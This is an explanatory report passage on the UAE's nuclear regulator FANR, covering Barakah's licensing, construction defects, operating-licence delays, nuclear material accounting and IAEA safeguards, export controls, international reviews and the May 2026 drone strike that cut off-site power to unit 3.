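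The scandal exposed a limit of the licensing review. A reviewer can show that a certain type of cable would survive an accident, but not that the cable installed in the plant is that type.

FANR inspected Barakah and its suppliers for counterfeit and fraudulent parts, and checked how ENEC and its main contractor looked for them. The trade journalist Thomson reported that FANR had found none at Barakah by April 2016. That finding is reassuring but not conclusive, because it came from FANR itself and a good forged certificate looks real. Viktorsson's 2012 slides also show that ENEC had delegated much of the quality assurance to KEPCO, so the first check on Korean suppliers was often done by another Korean company.

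FANR found other problems. By October 2012 it had recorded 19 findings at suppliers, 17 at ENEC and 10 at the site, most of them minor.

### Did FANR rely too much on South Korea?

The vendor country's regulator may not be a neutral source. Barakah was South Korea's first reactor export, and a serious objection from KINS would have embarrassed its own government. The IAEA's reviewers also saw a case in which KINS seemed to be providing a service to ENEC, and they warned FANR about conflicts of interest. One of the five IAEA reviewers who covered FANR's licensing work was a KINS employee, so that review was not fully independent either.

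Another danger is that if KINS had missed a design flaw, FANR could have missed it too, since FANR concentrated on what was different at Barakah. The reference plant could not reveal such a flaw either, because it had not yet started up.

NCG, a group of academics and other experts critical of nuclear power, criticizes Barakah's design in *Gulf Nuclear Ambition* (2019) for lacking a core catcher, a structure that would hold a molten core if it broke through the reactor vessel. The UAE government responds that the design has a large cavity under the vessel where water can cool the debris. A regulator that mostly examines departures from a foreign design may spend too little time questioning the original design.

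FANR did not simply accept the Korean conclusions. It asked KINS 1,100 questions, and none of its contractors was Korean. Its rules required an independent review of anything that contributed significantly to overall risk, and it criticised ENEC's analysis of severe accidents. The NRC also certified the APR1400 design, though only in 2019, seven years after FANR licensed construction.

Relying on KINS was reasonable for most of the design. Starting from nothing would not necessarily have been safer, because FANR's few experts would have spent much of their time repeating routine calculations and had less time to assess the effects of warm seawater or an airliner crash. Relying on KINS made less sense for checking Korean factories, where KINS inspectors supported FANR's, because South Korea's own controls had missed the forged certificates for years.

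### The voids in the concrete

The containment is meant to keep radioactive material inside if the reactor fails. At Barakah, its concrete walls hold steel cables under tension, protected by grease. In November 2018 Viktorsson told the trade journal Energy Intelligence that grease had appeared on the wall of unit 3's containment, according to an article republished by Transcend (2018). The grease had seeped into voids, pockets the concrete had not filled.

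ENEC confirmed the voids two weeks later. According to ENEC's *Quality Assurance in Action at Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant*, KEPCO had found them and ENEC had notified FANR. KEPCO, the Korean builders and a concrete expert hired by ENEC took part in the investigation. FANR reviewed the repair plan and the repairs. ENEC (2019) announced in April 2019 that all the repairs were complete.

The extent of the damage is disputed. Lowry (2018), a critic of nuclear power, cites a report in the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh that the problem first became known in August 2017 and that later checks found cracks in all four containments. ENEC says there were voids only in unit 3 and, on a small scale, in unit 2. Nobody has published inspection records that would settle the question.

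The builder found a defect, the owner reported it, and the regulator checked the repair, which is how the system was supposed to work. But the system was weak in that the companies that had poured the concrete helped investigate the defect, and the public learned of it from an interview and foreign newspapers. FANR could have dealt with much of the doubt by publishing its own findings.

### Why did the first reactor wait until 2020?

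On 26 March 2015, ENEC applied for a licence to operate units 1 and 2. FANR licensed unit 1 nearly five years later, on 16 February 2020, after a review that took about three times as long as the construction review. FANR reviewed 14,000 pages, made more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*.

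To get an operating licence, ENEC had to show that the finished systems worked as the safety analysis assumed, and that its staff, procedures and emergency plans were ready.

On 5 May 2017, four days after its target date for commercial operation, ENEC postponed the start to 2018. It said the delay would allow time for international assessments and serve "as a reinforcement of operational proficiency for plant personnel", Nuclear Engineering International reported. NucNet's *Fuel loading and operation of UAE's Barakah 1 delayed* adds that ENEC also cited lessons from Shin-Kori 3. That reactor had entered commercial service only in December 2016, so Barakah's future operators had little experience of the design to draw on.

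The second postponement was longer. In May 2018 Nawah, the operating company, moved fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020. It said it needed time to finish training operators and get FANR's approvals, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*.

Outsiders gave similar explanations. Reuters' *Arab world's first nuclear reactor delayed again over training* cited two sources who blamed training for the delay. *UAE's nuclear regulator close to issuing licence for Barakah plant* (Carvalho and Eltahir, 2019) reported problems with training enough local staff. MEES, an energy newsletter, described "management upheaval" while the completed reactor waited. World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review* (2018) reported that an IAEA team that visited in mid-2018 said the operator still had to finalise the arrangements it needed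 to be ready.

FANR also pointed to the operator, Nawah. In January 2018 Viktorsson said it was hard to say when Nawah would be ready. In April he said everything had to be "tip-top" before he gave the licence, according to The National's *UAE's first nuclear power plant delayed until late 2019 or 2020*. FANR certified the first group of reactor operators only in 2019, and it could not have licensed the plant without certified operators.

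The voids probably did not cause the delay. ENEC reported none in unit 1 and said the repairs to units 2 and 3 had not affected the schedule. If Hankyoreh was right that all four units had voids, the voids could have contributed, but the evidence that the training problem caused the delay is much stronger.

### Could FANR say no?

There is no public record of a formal decision by FANR to refuse Nawah a licence, although Reuters wrote that FANR "has refused" to give it one. Gulf News' *Operating licence for Barakah Nuclear Plant in final stages of approval* reported that Viktorsson said in March 2019 that FANR was not ready to issue the licence, but also that putting the plant into service was "purely in their hands", meaning Nawah and ENEC.

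FANR was at least able to wait before licensing a reactor. In March 2018, South Korea's president and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, attended a ceremony celebrating the completion of unit 1. FANR did not issue the unit's operating licence for almost two more years. A regulator that only did what the government wanted might have let the reactor start sooner.

But Nawah said it needed more time, so FANR did not have to overrule it. It would have been harder for FANR to refuse an operator that insisted it was ready and had the government's support. Nothing on the public record shows that FANR faced that situation with any of the four reactors. FANR may have rejected Nawah's plans in private, and its inspections may be one reason Nawah moved the date, but neither organisation has published the correspondence that would show this.

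## How does the UAE account for its nuclear material?

An operating licence allowed Nawah to load a reactor with roughly 100 tonnes of enriched uranium, and the UAE then had to be able to tell the IAEA where all of it was. FANR also runs the state system of accounting and control, which records all nuclear material in the country and reports it to the IAEA.

### Who reports to whom

The UAE's safeguards agreement requires it to account for its nuclear material. Every state with such an agreement must set up a national accounting system, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008). Article 5 of the UAE's nuclear law requires FANR to keep the national record, and Article 25 prohibits anyone from moving nuclear material into or out of a nuclear facility without a licence.

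Viktorsson's training-course summary of Article 39, in *Establishing a Regulatory Process, Participants and Rules* (2012), says that licence holders must keep accounting and operating records of their nuclear material and send FANR reports based on them, and that FANR must carry out inspections. FANR's regulation on the subject, FANR-REG-10, covers both the accounting system and the Additional Protocol.

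Accounting records show how much material a plant has and where it is. Operating records show what happened there, such as when a crane moved fuel or how much power a reactor produced. Inspectors can compare the two. If a crane lifted a fuel assembly on a day when the accounts show no movement, someone has to explain the discrepancy.

An operator prepares three main reports from these records. An inventory change report covers material that has arrived or left, a physical inventory listing lists what staff counted, and a material balance report compares the count with the records. FANR checks the reports and passes them to the IAEA. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state must report a change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and the result of a physical count within 30 days of the count.

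Barakah holds nearly all of the country's nuclear material, but many other organisations hold a little and must also report to FANR. Three FANR employees, Alhashimi, Brion and Al Shehhi, put the number of these small holders at about 80, out of roughly 4,000 FANR licence holders, in *The Evolution and Future of the UAE's Safeguards Systems* (2023). In most countries, a typical small holder is a company whose radiography equipment is shielded with depleted uranium.

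Under the UAE government's 2025 schedule of fines, the penalty is AED 150,000 (about $41,000) for losing control of nuclear material and AED 100,000 for failing to comply with the country's non-proliferation obligations. These fines can be a large expense for a small company.

FANR's records can reveal a theft or a careless operator. They offer foreign governments much less reassurance about the UAE itself, because a government that wanted to divert plutonium could order its own regulator to falsify the records. The IAEA therefore sends inspectors to check FANR's reports.

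### One refuelling, assembly by assembly

The accounts rest on a simple equation:

**opening stock + receipts − removals = closing stock**

The equation gives the amount of material that should be there, called the book inventory. The UK government's *Nuclear safeguards regulations pre consultation draft* defines it as the most recent physical inventory plus or minus every change since then. Staff then count the material, and any difference between the book inventory and the count is called "material unaccounted for".

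A reactor's fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of long metal rods filled with uranium pellets. Each assembly has its own identification number. Each Barakah reactor's core holds 241 assemblies, and about every 18 months the operator shuts the reactor down and replaces roughly a third of them.

Suppose one Barakah unit has refuelled once before and replaces 80 assemblies each time, an illustrative figure because the actual number varies. At the start, the unit has 241 assemblies in the core and 80 used ones in its storage pool.

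| Stage | New-fuel store | Core | Used-fuel pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 241 | 80 | 321 |
| 80 new assemblies arrive | 80 | 241 | 80 | 401 |
| Operators move 80 used assemblies to the pool | 80 | 161 | 160 | 401 |
| Operators load the 80 new assemblies | 0 | 241 | 160 | 401 |

The balance for the unit is 321 + 80 − 0 = 401 assemblies. Removals are zero because the used assemblies have only moved within the unit. They would count as removals if Nawah shipped them to another site. Without such shipments, the unit's stock grows at every refuelling, even though the number of assemblies in the core stays the same.

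The accounts balance if inspectors find 401 assemblies whose identification numbers and locations match the records. If they find only 400, either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing. An assembly would be hard to lose by accident, because it is more than four metres long and weighs over half a tonne.

The operator must also keep accounts in kilograms, which are more complicated because the reactor changes the material. A new assembly contains over 400 kg of uranium and no plutonium. After several years in the core, it contains less uranium and very roughly 4 to 5 kg of plutonium. The operator calculates these changes with computer models and records them as nuclear loss and nuclear production, so the equation still balances.

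The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make one bomb. Two used assemblies contain about that much, and the 80 in the example contain enough for about 45 bombs. Someone would still have to separate the plutonium from the fuel, but inspectors care about even a single missing assembly.

### Why powder and liquid are harder to count

At Barakah, the operator's estimate of the plutonium in a fuel assembly could be wrong by several percent without affecting the count of assemblies. This is because each assembly stays in one piece, and inspectors can check its identification number without opening it.

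Plants that process nuclear material handle it in bulk, not as items they can count. An enrichment plant handles uranium as a gas, a reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel in acid, and a fuel factory works with powder. Staff have to weigh the material, take samples and analyse them, and every measurement has some error. Some material also sticks to pipes and filters or ends up in waste. The books therefore almost never match the measured amount exactly, even if everyone is honest.

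A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year. If the overall measurement error is 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. If the annual count is 20 kg short, the cause could be measurement error, plutonium left in the pipes, or a theft of more than two bombs' worth, and the annual balance alone cannot show which. Operators and inspectors can reduce the problem by drawing up balances more often and for smaller parts of the plant. Inspectors may also need to be on site whenever the plant is running. These measures are expensive and still leave some uncertainty.

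By giving up enrichment and reprocessing, the UAE avoided the two kinds of plant whose accounts matter most for weapons. It also needed fewer specialists in measurement and statistics, which helped a regulator short of experienced staff. The ban only partly explains why the UAE's accounts are simple. The country also buys finished fuel assemblies, so it doesn't need an ordinary uranium fuel factory, which would handle powder too. Neither the law's ban nor the list of sensitive facilities in the agreement with Washington includes such a factory.

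Counting whole assemblies is not enough, because an assembly with the right identification number might not contain the right material. Someone could replace it with a dummy or remove some of its rods. IAEA inspectors therefore also test the fuel. For example, used fuel gives off a faint blue light under water, and inspectors have instruments that can distinguish its glow from a dummy's.

### Seals, cameras and visits

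The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor the fuel between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or hatch, though it does not keep anyone out. Cameras record movements around the spent fuel pool and the reactor. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors can rely on much of their previous count without repeating it.

At a reactor of this type, refuelling is the best time to check the core, because inspectors can look into the open reactor and compare the assemblies with the operator's list. Once the crew puts the lid back, nobody can reach the fuel without shutting down the reactor and lifting the lid again, which would be very hard to hide from a camera. The fuel in the pool is always accessible, so it needs closer attention.

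FANR and the IAEA planned the safeguards equipment early in the design and construction of Barakah, according to *Safeguards Licencing at Nuclear Facilities in the UAE*, a short summary published by APSN, a network of safeguards bodies in Asia and the Pacific. Early planning helps because it is easier to run a camera cable through a wall before the concrete sets. The summary also advises newcomers to decide early who will pay for the equipment and to consider how to maintain it.

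Inspectors also need access to the plant. *UAE Safeguards* (Qassim, Al Suwaidi and colleagues, 2018) describes how FANR arranged with other Emirati authorities for IAEA inspectors to enter at short notice. An inspector with the right to arrive within 24 hours can't use it if getting a gate pass takes three days.

As of 2023, FANR also carried out its own safeguards inspections at Barakah, about one a quarter, according to Alhashimi and colleagues. Early each year, it checked that the site description was correct and complete before sending the IAEA the annual update that the Additional Protocol requires.

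### How FANR built the system

FANR had several years to prepare before the first fuel arrived, while the small quantities protocol still applied. It used this period to hire staff, write regulations, test software and hold workshops for companies that might not have known they had to report their nuclear material.

At first, licence holders reported on paper, and FANR's staff did the calculations in Microsoft Excel. The staff then built a prototype database, mainly to find out what they needed. By the time FANR asked software companies to bid for a permanent system, its Emirati staff knew enough to write the specification and test what the supplier delivered. Had FANR bought the expensive software first, it would have had to rely on the supplier to define its requirements. FANR later replaced the paper forms for small holders with a website that checks entries for errors before accepting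 them.

FANR at first issued separate licences for safeguards, but by 2020 it had combined safeguards, safety and security in a single licence. Alhashimi and colleagues recommend that other newcomers combine the three early, because changing over was difficult, especially in the computer systems.

By November 2012, FANR also had a cooperation agreement with the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control, according to Viktorsson. The institute supports safeguards and export controls in South Korea. Barakah's reference plant was under construction there at the time, so the institute was preparing to account for the same type of fuel in the same type of reactor.

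In May 2014 the IAEA sent an advisory mission to examine the national accounting system. The UAE's *National Progress Report* to the Nuclear Security Summit says the mission covered all aspects of safeguards, including nuclear material accounting and export control. Qassim and colleagues, who all worked for FANR, wrote that the mission confirmed the system was effective and efficient. But the UAE then had no operating reactor and only small amounts of nuclear material. The mission could judge whether FANR had suitable rules, staff and procedures, but not how well they would work during a refuelling.

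In 2017, FANR prepared the UAE's initial inventory, which listed all nuclear material in the country and who held it. This was the opening balance for all later accounts, so material missing from it could have stayed off the books for years without causing any discrepancy. IAEA inspectors visited Barakah and some of the small holders to check the list and found it correct and complete, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA verifies UAE nuclear material inventory* (2017).

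By 2018, FANR's staff described the UAE as applying its safeguards agreement in full, but the small quantities protocol seems to have formally ended later. An IAEA statement published by UNIDIR (2026), a United Nations research institute, lists the UAE's decision to rescind the protocol among changes since a 2019 conference. The timing probably made little practical difference, since the arrival of reactor fuel would have ended the protocol anyway.

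### Imports and exports

Some of the equipment a nuclear programme needs could also help a weapons programme elsewhere, so FANR tracks imported pumps, instruments, software and technical documents as well as fuel. Its regulation for this, FANR-REG-09, follows the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which include both items made for nuclear use and "dual-use" items that also have ordinary industrial uses.

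*Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) Experiences with Hybrid Export/Import Inspection Techniques* (Al Zaabi, AlHashmi and colleagues, 2021), written by five FANR employees, describes how this works at Barakah. ENEC and Nawah notify FANR of individual transfers and send a full report every quarter. FANR compares the report with the notifications and supporting documents. Its inspectors then visit the plant, normally for about three days, and compare the equipment in the stores and reactor buildings with the packing lists. They check technology by picking documents at random from the companies' database.

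FANR uses the results to prepare a quarterly declaration to the IAEA. The Additional Protocol requires states to declare their exports of certain equipment, but they only have to confirm imports if the IAEA asks. The UAE has chosen to declare all such imports without being asked. This lets the IAEA compare what other countries say they sold to the UAE with what the UAE says it received, and ask about any differences.

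During the pandemic, FANR's specialists could not travel to the plant. An inspector already living on site checked the equipment, while the specialists questioned the company and reviewed documents online. Al Zaabi and colleagues suggest that FANR could keep doing some of the work this way. That seems reasonable for documents, but someone still has to check the equipment in person.

The UAE keeps a second set of accounts for its promises to foreign suppliers. A fuel assembly made in South Korea could contain uranium that one country mined and another enriched, and each country may attach conditions to its use. In 2023 the UAE had ten nuclear cooperation agreements, many with their own rules on notices, consents and reports. Alhashimi and colleagues warned that a process with so many participants is easy to lose track of and can cause expensive delays for the operator. FANR was studying whether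 a distributed ledger, a shared database in which no participant can change past entries without the others noticing, could help. Such a ledger could show who had agreed to what, but not whether the equipment in the warehouse matched the entry.

Controlling goods that only pass through the UAE is much harder than checking deliveries to one plant. In the early 2000s, the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan used companies in Dubai to ship centrifuge parts to Libya. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project that scores countries on disarmament and non-proliferation, noted that the UAE's export rules include a "catch-all" control, which can cover goods that are not on any list. It said it was unclear how effectively the UAE had applied its controls. FANR's careful work at Barakah is little evidence of how well they work, because smuggled centrifuge parts would not pass through a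 power plant.

### What the inspection figures show

Aletihad reported that FANR carried out 48 safeguards inspections and 98 import and export control inspections in 2025. It put the number of inspections at Barakah that year at only 36, covering safety and security as well as non-proliferation. Most of the 146 safeguards and import and export control inspections must therefore have taken place elsewhere, unless FANR counted some visits to the plant more than once.

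If FANR still inspected Barakah's nuclear material about four times a year, it had about 44 safeguards inspections left for the 80 small holders, an average of one visit each roughly every two years. FANR goes more often to organisations with more material, more transactions, a poor record or high staff turnover, which it has found leads to worse compliance.

The totals show that FANR is active, but not what its inspectors found. Each year, FANR could publish how many discrepancies it found, how large they were and how long they took to resolve, without helping anyone steal nuclear material.

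### The "broader conclusion"

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state where it applies safeguards. For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the usual conclusion is that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". This means the IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material. It does not establish whether the state has undeclared material.

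The broader conclusion is that *all* nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities. To draw it, the IAEA must find no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. A state is eligible only if it has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

The IAEA compares evidence including the state's reports and declarations, inspection results, open sources and information from third parties, according to Aletihad's *UAE maintains IAEA's Broader conclusion for 3rd consecutive year* (2025). It looks for inconsistencies. For instance, a country that says it has no interest in enrichment but publishes research on centrifuges would have to explain the discrepancy. The IAEA's conclusion is a judgement that the evidence is consistent rather than proof.

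The Additional Protocol does not guarantee the broader conclusion. In 2022, 134 states had both agreements in force, and the IAEA drew the conclusion for 74 of them. Two of them, the UAE and Paraguay, received it for the first time, according to the IAEA's announcement.

The UAE's Protocol entered into force in December 2010, and the first year with a broader conclusion came 12 years later. Part of the wait was probably due to the programme itself, which the IAEA had to understand while it changed every year. The UAE was building four reactors and receiving its first fuel and equipment, and it completed the last of the detailed technical arrangements with the IAEA only in 2021. The long wait is therefore not evidence that the IAEA suspected anything.

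In June 2025, the UAE's state news agency announced that the country had received the IAEA's broader conclusion for the third year in a row. The IAEA reports on a year only after it has ended, so this conclusion covered 2024, following those for 2022 and 2023. When Viktorsson said in February 2026 that the UAE had achieved the status "in 2025 for the third consecutive year", he was giving the year the UAE received the conclusion, which can easily be mistaken for the year it covered. A broader conclusion for 2025 would be the fourth.

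More importantly, the June 2025 announcement also mistakenly said the conclusion affirmed that all "declared" nuclear material was in peaceful use. The UAE could have received that weaker conclusion without the Additional Protocol.

Because of the broader conclusion, the IAEA has begun to apply "integrated safeguards" in the UAE, which allow it to inspect less often. Stolen used fuel is much less useful to a country that has no secret reprocessing plant. If the IAEA is confident that there is no such plant, it can check used fuel less often and rely more on visits at short notice. This saves money for the IAEA, FANR and Nawah, but makes the annual judgement about undeclared activities more important.

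A state can lose the conclusion without doing anything wrong. The IAEA again could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared, according to a European Union statement to the IAEA's board (EEAS, *EU statement agenda item 5c safeguards*). The drone strike on Barakah in May 2026 did not by itself create a comparable problem, since the fire was outside the inner perimeter. But if fighting kept inspectors away from the plant for long enough, the IAEA might be unable to confirm that all the fuel was there, even if none was missing.

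## How has the regulator performed since the reactors started?

By December 2026, Barakah's four reactors had run commercially for a combined total of about 16 years without a serious accident. This is weak evidence of how well FANR regulates. Designers of modern reactors aim for fewer than one core-damaging accident per 100,000 years of operation, so a plant with a poor regulator could easily run for 16 years without one. FANR's inspections, its response to the drone strike of May 2026 and the verdicts of foreign reviewers are more informative.

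### Inspections at the plant

FANR carried out 47 inspections at Barakah in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Unit 4 started up in March 2024 and went through six months of tests, which inspectors have to watch. No reactor was starting up in 2025, which may explain the drop.

FANR made over 580 inspections of all kinds in 2024, according to Gulf News' *New FANR report reveals how nuclear safety protects daily life of residents*, so about 530 were outside the plant. In 2025 it made more than 800 inspections at hospitals, industrial firms and other licence holders, according to Aletihad's *FANR highlights nuclear safety, security achievements in 2025 Annual Report* (2026). If FANR counted the same way in both years, it inspected these smaller users much more once the last reactor was running.

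FANR's 36 inspections in 2025 took almost 1,300 person-days, Aletihad (2026) reported. That is about 36 person-days each, equivalent to six people working for six days. Person-days measure effort better than the number of inspections does, because an inspection could take a morning to check one pump or two weeks to check the plant's whole electrical system. The fall from 47 inspections to 36 therefore doesn't by itself show that FANR did less.

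FANR also has eight resident inspectors who work permanently at the plant (Rasheed, 2026, *UAE regulator intensifies oversight of Barakah Nuclear Power Plant operations and safety*), or two for each reactor. If each works about 220 days a year, they provide 1,760 person-days, more than the total for all 36 inspections, so that total probably leaves out much of their daily monitoring. Resident inspectors can see how a plant runs when nobody has prepared for a visit, but they can also grow too friendly with the people they inspect. American regulators deal with this by moving residents to another plant after some years. FANR can't do the same because it has only one plant to oversee.

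In 2025 FANR certified more than 40 reactor operators and senior operators, who work in the control rooms. Nobody may do these jobs without a certificate, so FANR directly controls who runs the reactors. The number of candidates who failed would be a better sign of how strict FANR is than the number who passed.

FANR's most thorough check of an operating reactor is probably still to come. IAEA standards recommend a periodic safety review about every ten years, in which the operator compares the whole plant with current rules and examines how its equipment has aged. The regulator then decides what the operator must improve. In February 2020, FANR licensed unit 1 to operate, so on that schedule its first review would be due around 2030. The Korean reference plant started about four years earlier and should be reviewed first, which would again give FANR a Korean review to learn from.

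### What FANR doesn't publish

FANR publishes its regulations and an annual report, and its managers give briefings to the press. These sources mostly give counts of FANR's activities. Aletihad's account of the 2025 annual report covers inspections, 15 emergency exercises and 10 research projects, but it gives no figure for violations at Barakah and mentions no penalties.

Nawah may have broken no important rule that year, or FANR may have dealt with violations privately. The number of inspections doesn't show which is true, though the implications for the plant would be very different.

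The nuclear law already requires FANR to publish all penalties and summaries of its inspection findings. The NRC, the American regulator, discloses more. It publishes its safety inspection reports on each American reactor, including minor violations, and regularly rates the plants' performance. An outsider can follow a faulty valve from the first report to the repair. FANR could do the same for Barakah without revealing anything useful to an attacker if it withheld security details, as the NRC does.

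### Fifteen years of visiting reviewers

In September 2018, Al Kaabi told the IAEA that the UAE had completed ten major review missions (IAEA, 2018). The table lists the main safety missions among them, along with later missions.

| Date | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | FANR and the regulatory framework | 48 findings to address |
| January–February 2015 | Follow-up on the framework | 43 of the 48 addressed, and new recommendations |
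| March 2015 | Emergency planning for Barakah | Sound national structure, but FANR's emergency staffing looked insufficient |
| 2017, follow-up in 2022 | Operational safety at Barakah | Operator fully addressed the findings |
| June–July 2018 | Nuclear infrastructure | Nearly complete, with further action needed |
| September 2019 | Follow-up on emergency planning | Most recommendations closed |
| October 2026 (reported) | Response to the drone strike | Effective response, with recommendations |
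| November 2026 (reported) | How FANR learns from Barakah's operation | Several good practices |

Addressing 43 of 48 findings in just over three years is good progress, but the count gives a missing procedure the same weight as the lack of any appeal outside FANR's board. The IAEA (2015) also announced new recommendations from the follow-up team, which said that the government still needed a national policy for used fuel and radioactive waste, and that FANR needed more capacity to enforce the rules on transporting radioactive material. The team also urged the government to finish its system of fines. The Cabinet adopted one six months later, although work on it had begun before the visit.

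The IAEA's *Peer Review of the Arrangements in the United Arab Emirates* (2015) cautions that the number of findings is "in no way a measure" of how good a country's emergency arrangements are.

The reviewers thought the country's general crisis system was clear and tested, and that the UAE was right to build its nuclear plans on it. But FANR's own arrangements appeared insufficient. In an emergency, FANR had to send qualified people to at least eight positions in the organisation managing the response outside the plant. Its plan did not describe these roles or explain how FANR would keep them filled if the emergency lasted for days.

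The emergency plans for the plant and the surrounding area also didn't fully match. Builders would still be working on the other reactors when the first one started, so a serious emergency could mean evacuating about 17,000 workers. The plan for the surrounding area left out this evacuation, although the authorities there would have to receive the workers and check them for contamination.

The reviewers also highlighted station blackout, in which a reactor loses both its outside power and its emergency generators. In the plant's own risk assessment, such accidents accounted for most of the risk of core damage. The reviewers concluded that the UAE particularly needed to be able to respond well to a loss of power, and 11 years later it had to respond to one.

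In 2019, a follow-up team closed most of the recommendations. The IAEA praised a new joint team for measuring radiation in people, food and the environment, but noted that the government's strategy for protecting the public was still a draft. The 2015 reviewers had already asked the authorities to review and clarify that strategy.

The IAEA's 2018 infrastructure mission was its first for a country about to start its first reactor. The operational safety review examined the operator rather than FANR. According to the IAEA (2022), a team returned five years after the first visit and concluded that the operator had fully addressed the original findings.

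The latest IAEA mission examined how FANR collects lessons from running Barakah and uses them in its inspections, safety assessments and decisions. *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية تشيد بإنجازات الإمارات في الأمان النووي* (2026), a state news agency article published in Al Bayan, describes the good practices the team found but mentions no recommendations. IAEA teams nearly always make recommendations, so the article probably leaves some out.

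### How much are these reviews worth?

The host country decides when to invite reviewers, what they examine and whether to act on their advice. The IAEA publishes the report of an infrastructure mission 90 days after delivering it, unless the country objects in writing. A government that feared a bad result could keep the report private or not ask for a review at all.

The IAEA also has an interest in the UAE's success, because a serious failure at Barakah would embarrass the agency too. The UAE was the first user of several services that the IAEA developed for countries new to nuclear power, and the agency's head of nuclear energy said in 2018 that it was glad to have contributed to the programme's success.

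These are reasons to doubt the reviewers' praise more than their criticism. They were guests of the government, and their employer wants the programme to succeed, so they had little reason to invent problems. They were probably right when they wrote that FANR's emergency staffing looked insufficient, and the UAE deserves some credit for letting others read that. But even a candid review covers only what a team can see in one or two weeks, and few of the missions took place while all four reactors were running.

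The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires every member to submit national reports, which the other members review and question. The UAE presented its tenth report in 2026. Rasheed writes in *UAE showcases nuclear safety progress at international review meeting* that FANR had updated its rules on cybersecurity and physical protection and strengthened its certification of plant staff. The weakness of this process is that each government writes its own report and nobody visits the plant to check it.

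### The drone strike of 17 May 2026

The strike came during the US and Israeli war with Iran. On a Sunday morning, three drones crossed into the UAE from the west. Emirati forces intercepted two, and the third hit an electrical generator outside Barakah's inner perimeter, starting a fire. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the drone carried a "significant explosive payload" (IAEA, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and radiation levels stayed normal.

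Unit 3 lost its off-site power, the electricity a plant draws from the grid. Emergency diesel generators supplied the unit for about 24 hours, until engineers restored off-site power on 18 May. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) calls this the first known case of a military attack cutting off-site power to an operating commercial reactor.

A reactor needs electricity even after it shuts down. The chain reaction ends within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Several hours later, that heat is still roughly 1 percent of full power, or about 40 MW for a reactor of Barakah's size. Pumps have to carry it away, or the water around the fuel eventually boils off and the fuel melts. Grossi therefore considered the strike potentially more dangerous than the situation at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant that Russia occupies (Witherspoon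 and Gregory, *Drone attack on UAE's Barakah more dangerous than Zaporizhzhia*, 2026). Zaporizhzhia's six reactors have been in cold shutdown since late 2022, so their fuel produces far less heat.

The strike removed one layer of protection and left the plant relying on its diesel generators. If those had failed too, unit 3 would have been in a station blackout. After Fukushima, ENEC had planned to make the plant's batteries last 16 hours, but the outage lasted about 24, so the operators would have needed mobile generators or power from another unit's diesels. ENEC had planned for both. There is no sign that the diesels gave any trouble, so the plant never needed these measures.

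Neither FANR's statements on the day nor Grossi's statement to the IAEA's board explains how a fire in a generator cut the supply from the grid. The drone may have damaged other equipment nearby. Grossi later referred to an "electrical installation", and The National's *UN's nuclear chief tells of extreme gravity of Barakah power plant attack* (2026) reported him saying that the strike hit structures that supply power for safety functions. He called the strike a "very carefully targeted operation".

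### What FANR did and what it told the public

In the first official announcement that afternoon, FANR said the fire had not affected the plant's safety and that "all units are operating as normal", according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi authorities respond to fire incident from drone strike* (2026). PBS's *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant* (2026) reported both this statement and the IAEA's announcement that emergency diesel generators were powering one reactor.

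FANR's claim was misleading at best, because a reactor that depends on its emergency generators isn't operating as normal, even if it is safe. Grossi later said the authorities had reacted quickly by shutting down a reactor because of the loss of external power (Arab News, *IAEA says it is offering technical support to UAE*, 2026). FANR may have issued its statement before it had all the facts, or to prevent panic. Either way, people in the UAE learned about the emergency generators from the IAEA and not from their own regulator.

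FANR also issued a longer statement, reported in Hilotin's *Electrical generator fire outside Barakah Plant perimeter did not affect its safety*. The statement left out the phrase about normal operation but still did not mention the loss of power. FANR said it was monitoring radiation and the state of the plant, checking with the operator that the plant's systems were intact, and assessing the event under national procedures. It asked the public to rely on official sources and avoid rumours. That request would have been more persuasive if FANR's own account had been complete.

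Outsiders praised FANR's technical response. Grossi commended the operator and the regulator's people at the site for their "prompt and extremely professional reaction", and told reporters that the plant had passed a "test of fire" with "flying colours". He had visited the plant and spoken to the shift that was on duty, so he wasn't relying only on official statements. But he also told the board that the IAEA had trained these people, and he was running for UN secretary-general, which required governments' support.

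Al Kaabi visited Barakah in June as FANR's new director general and met the teams that had responded. Gulf News paraphrased Al Kaabi as telling inspectors to keep the plant safe "under all operating conditions". FANR's statements leave out some important details, including what its resident inspectors did in the first hours and whether unit 3 needed its approval to restart.

### Who launched the drones?

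The Emirati government at first said only that the drones had come from the direction of the western border. On 19 May its defence ministry said it had tracked all three to Iraqi territory (Euronews, 2026). The UAE blamed pro-Iranian militants there (Space War, *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*). Iraq condemned the attack and said it was investigating (The National, 2026).

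The UN Security Council held an emergency meeting the same day. The American representative blamed Iran, acting directly or through its allies. Russia and China said that attacks on nuclear plants were unacceptable, but pointed to the earlier American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, according to the United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*. On 26 May the Council condemned the strike.

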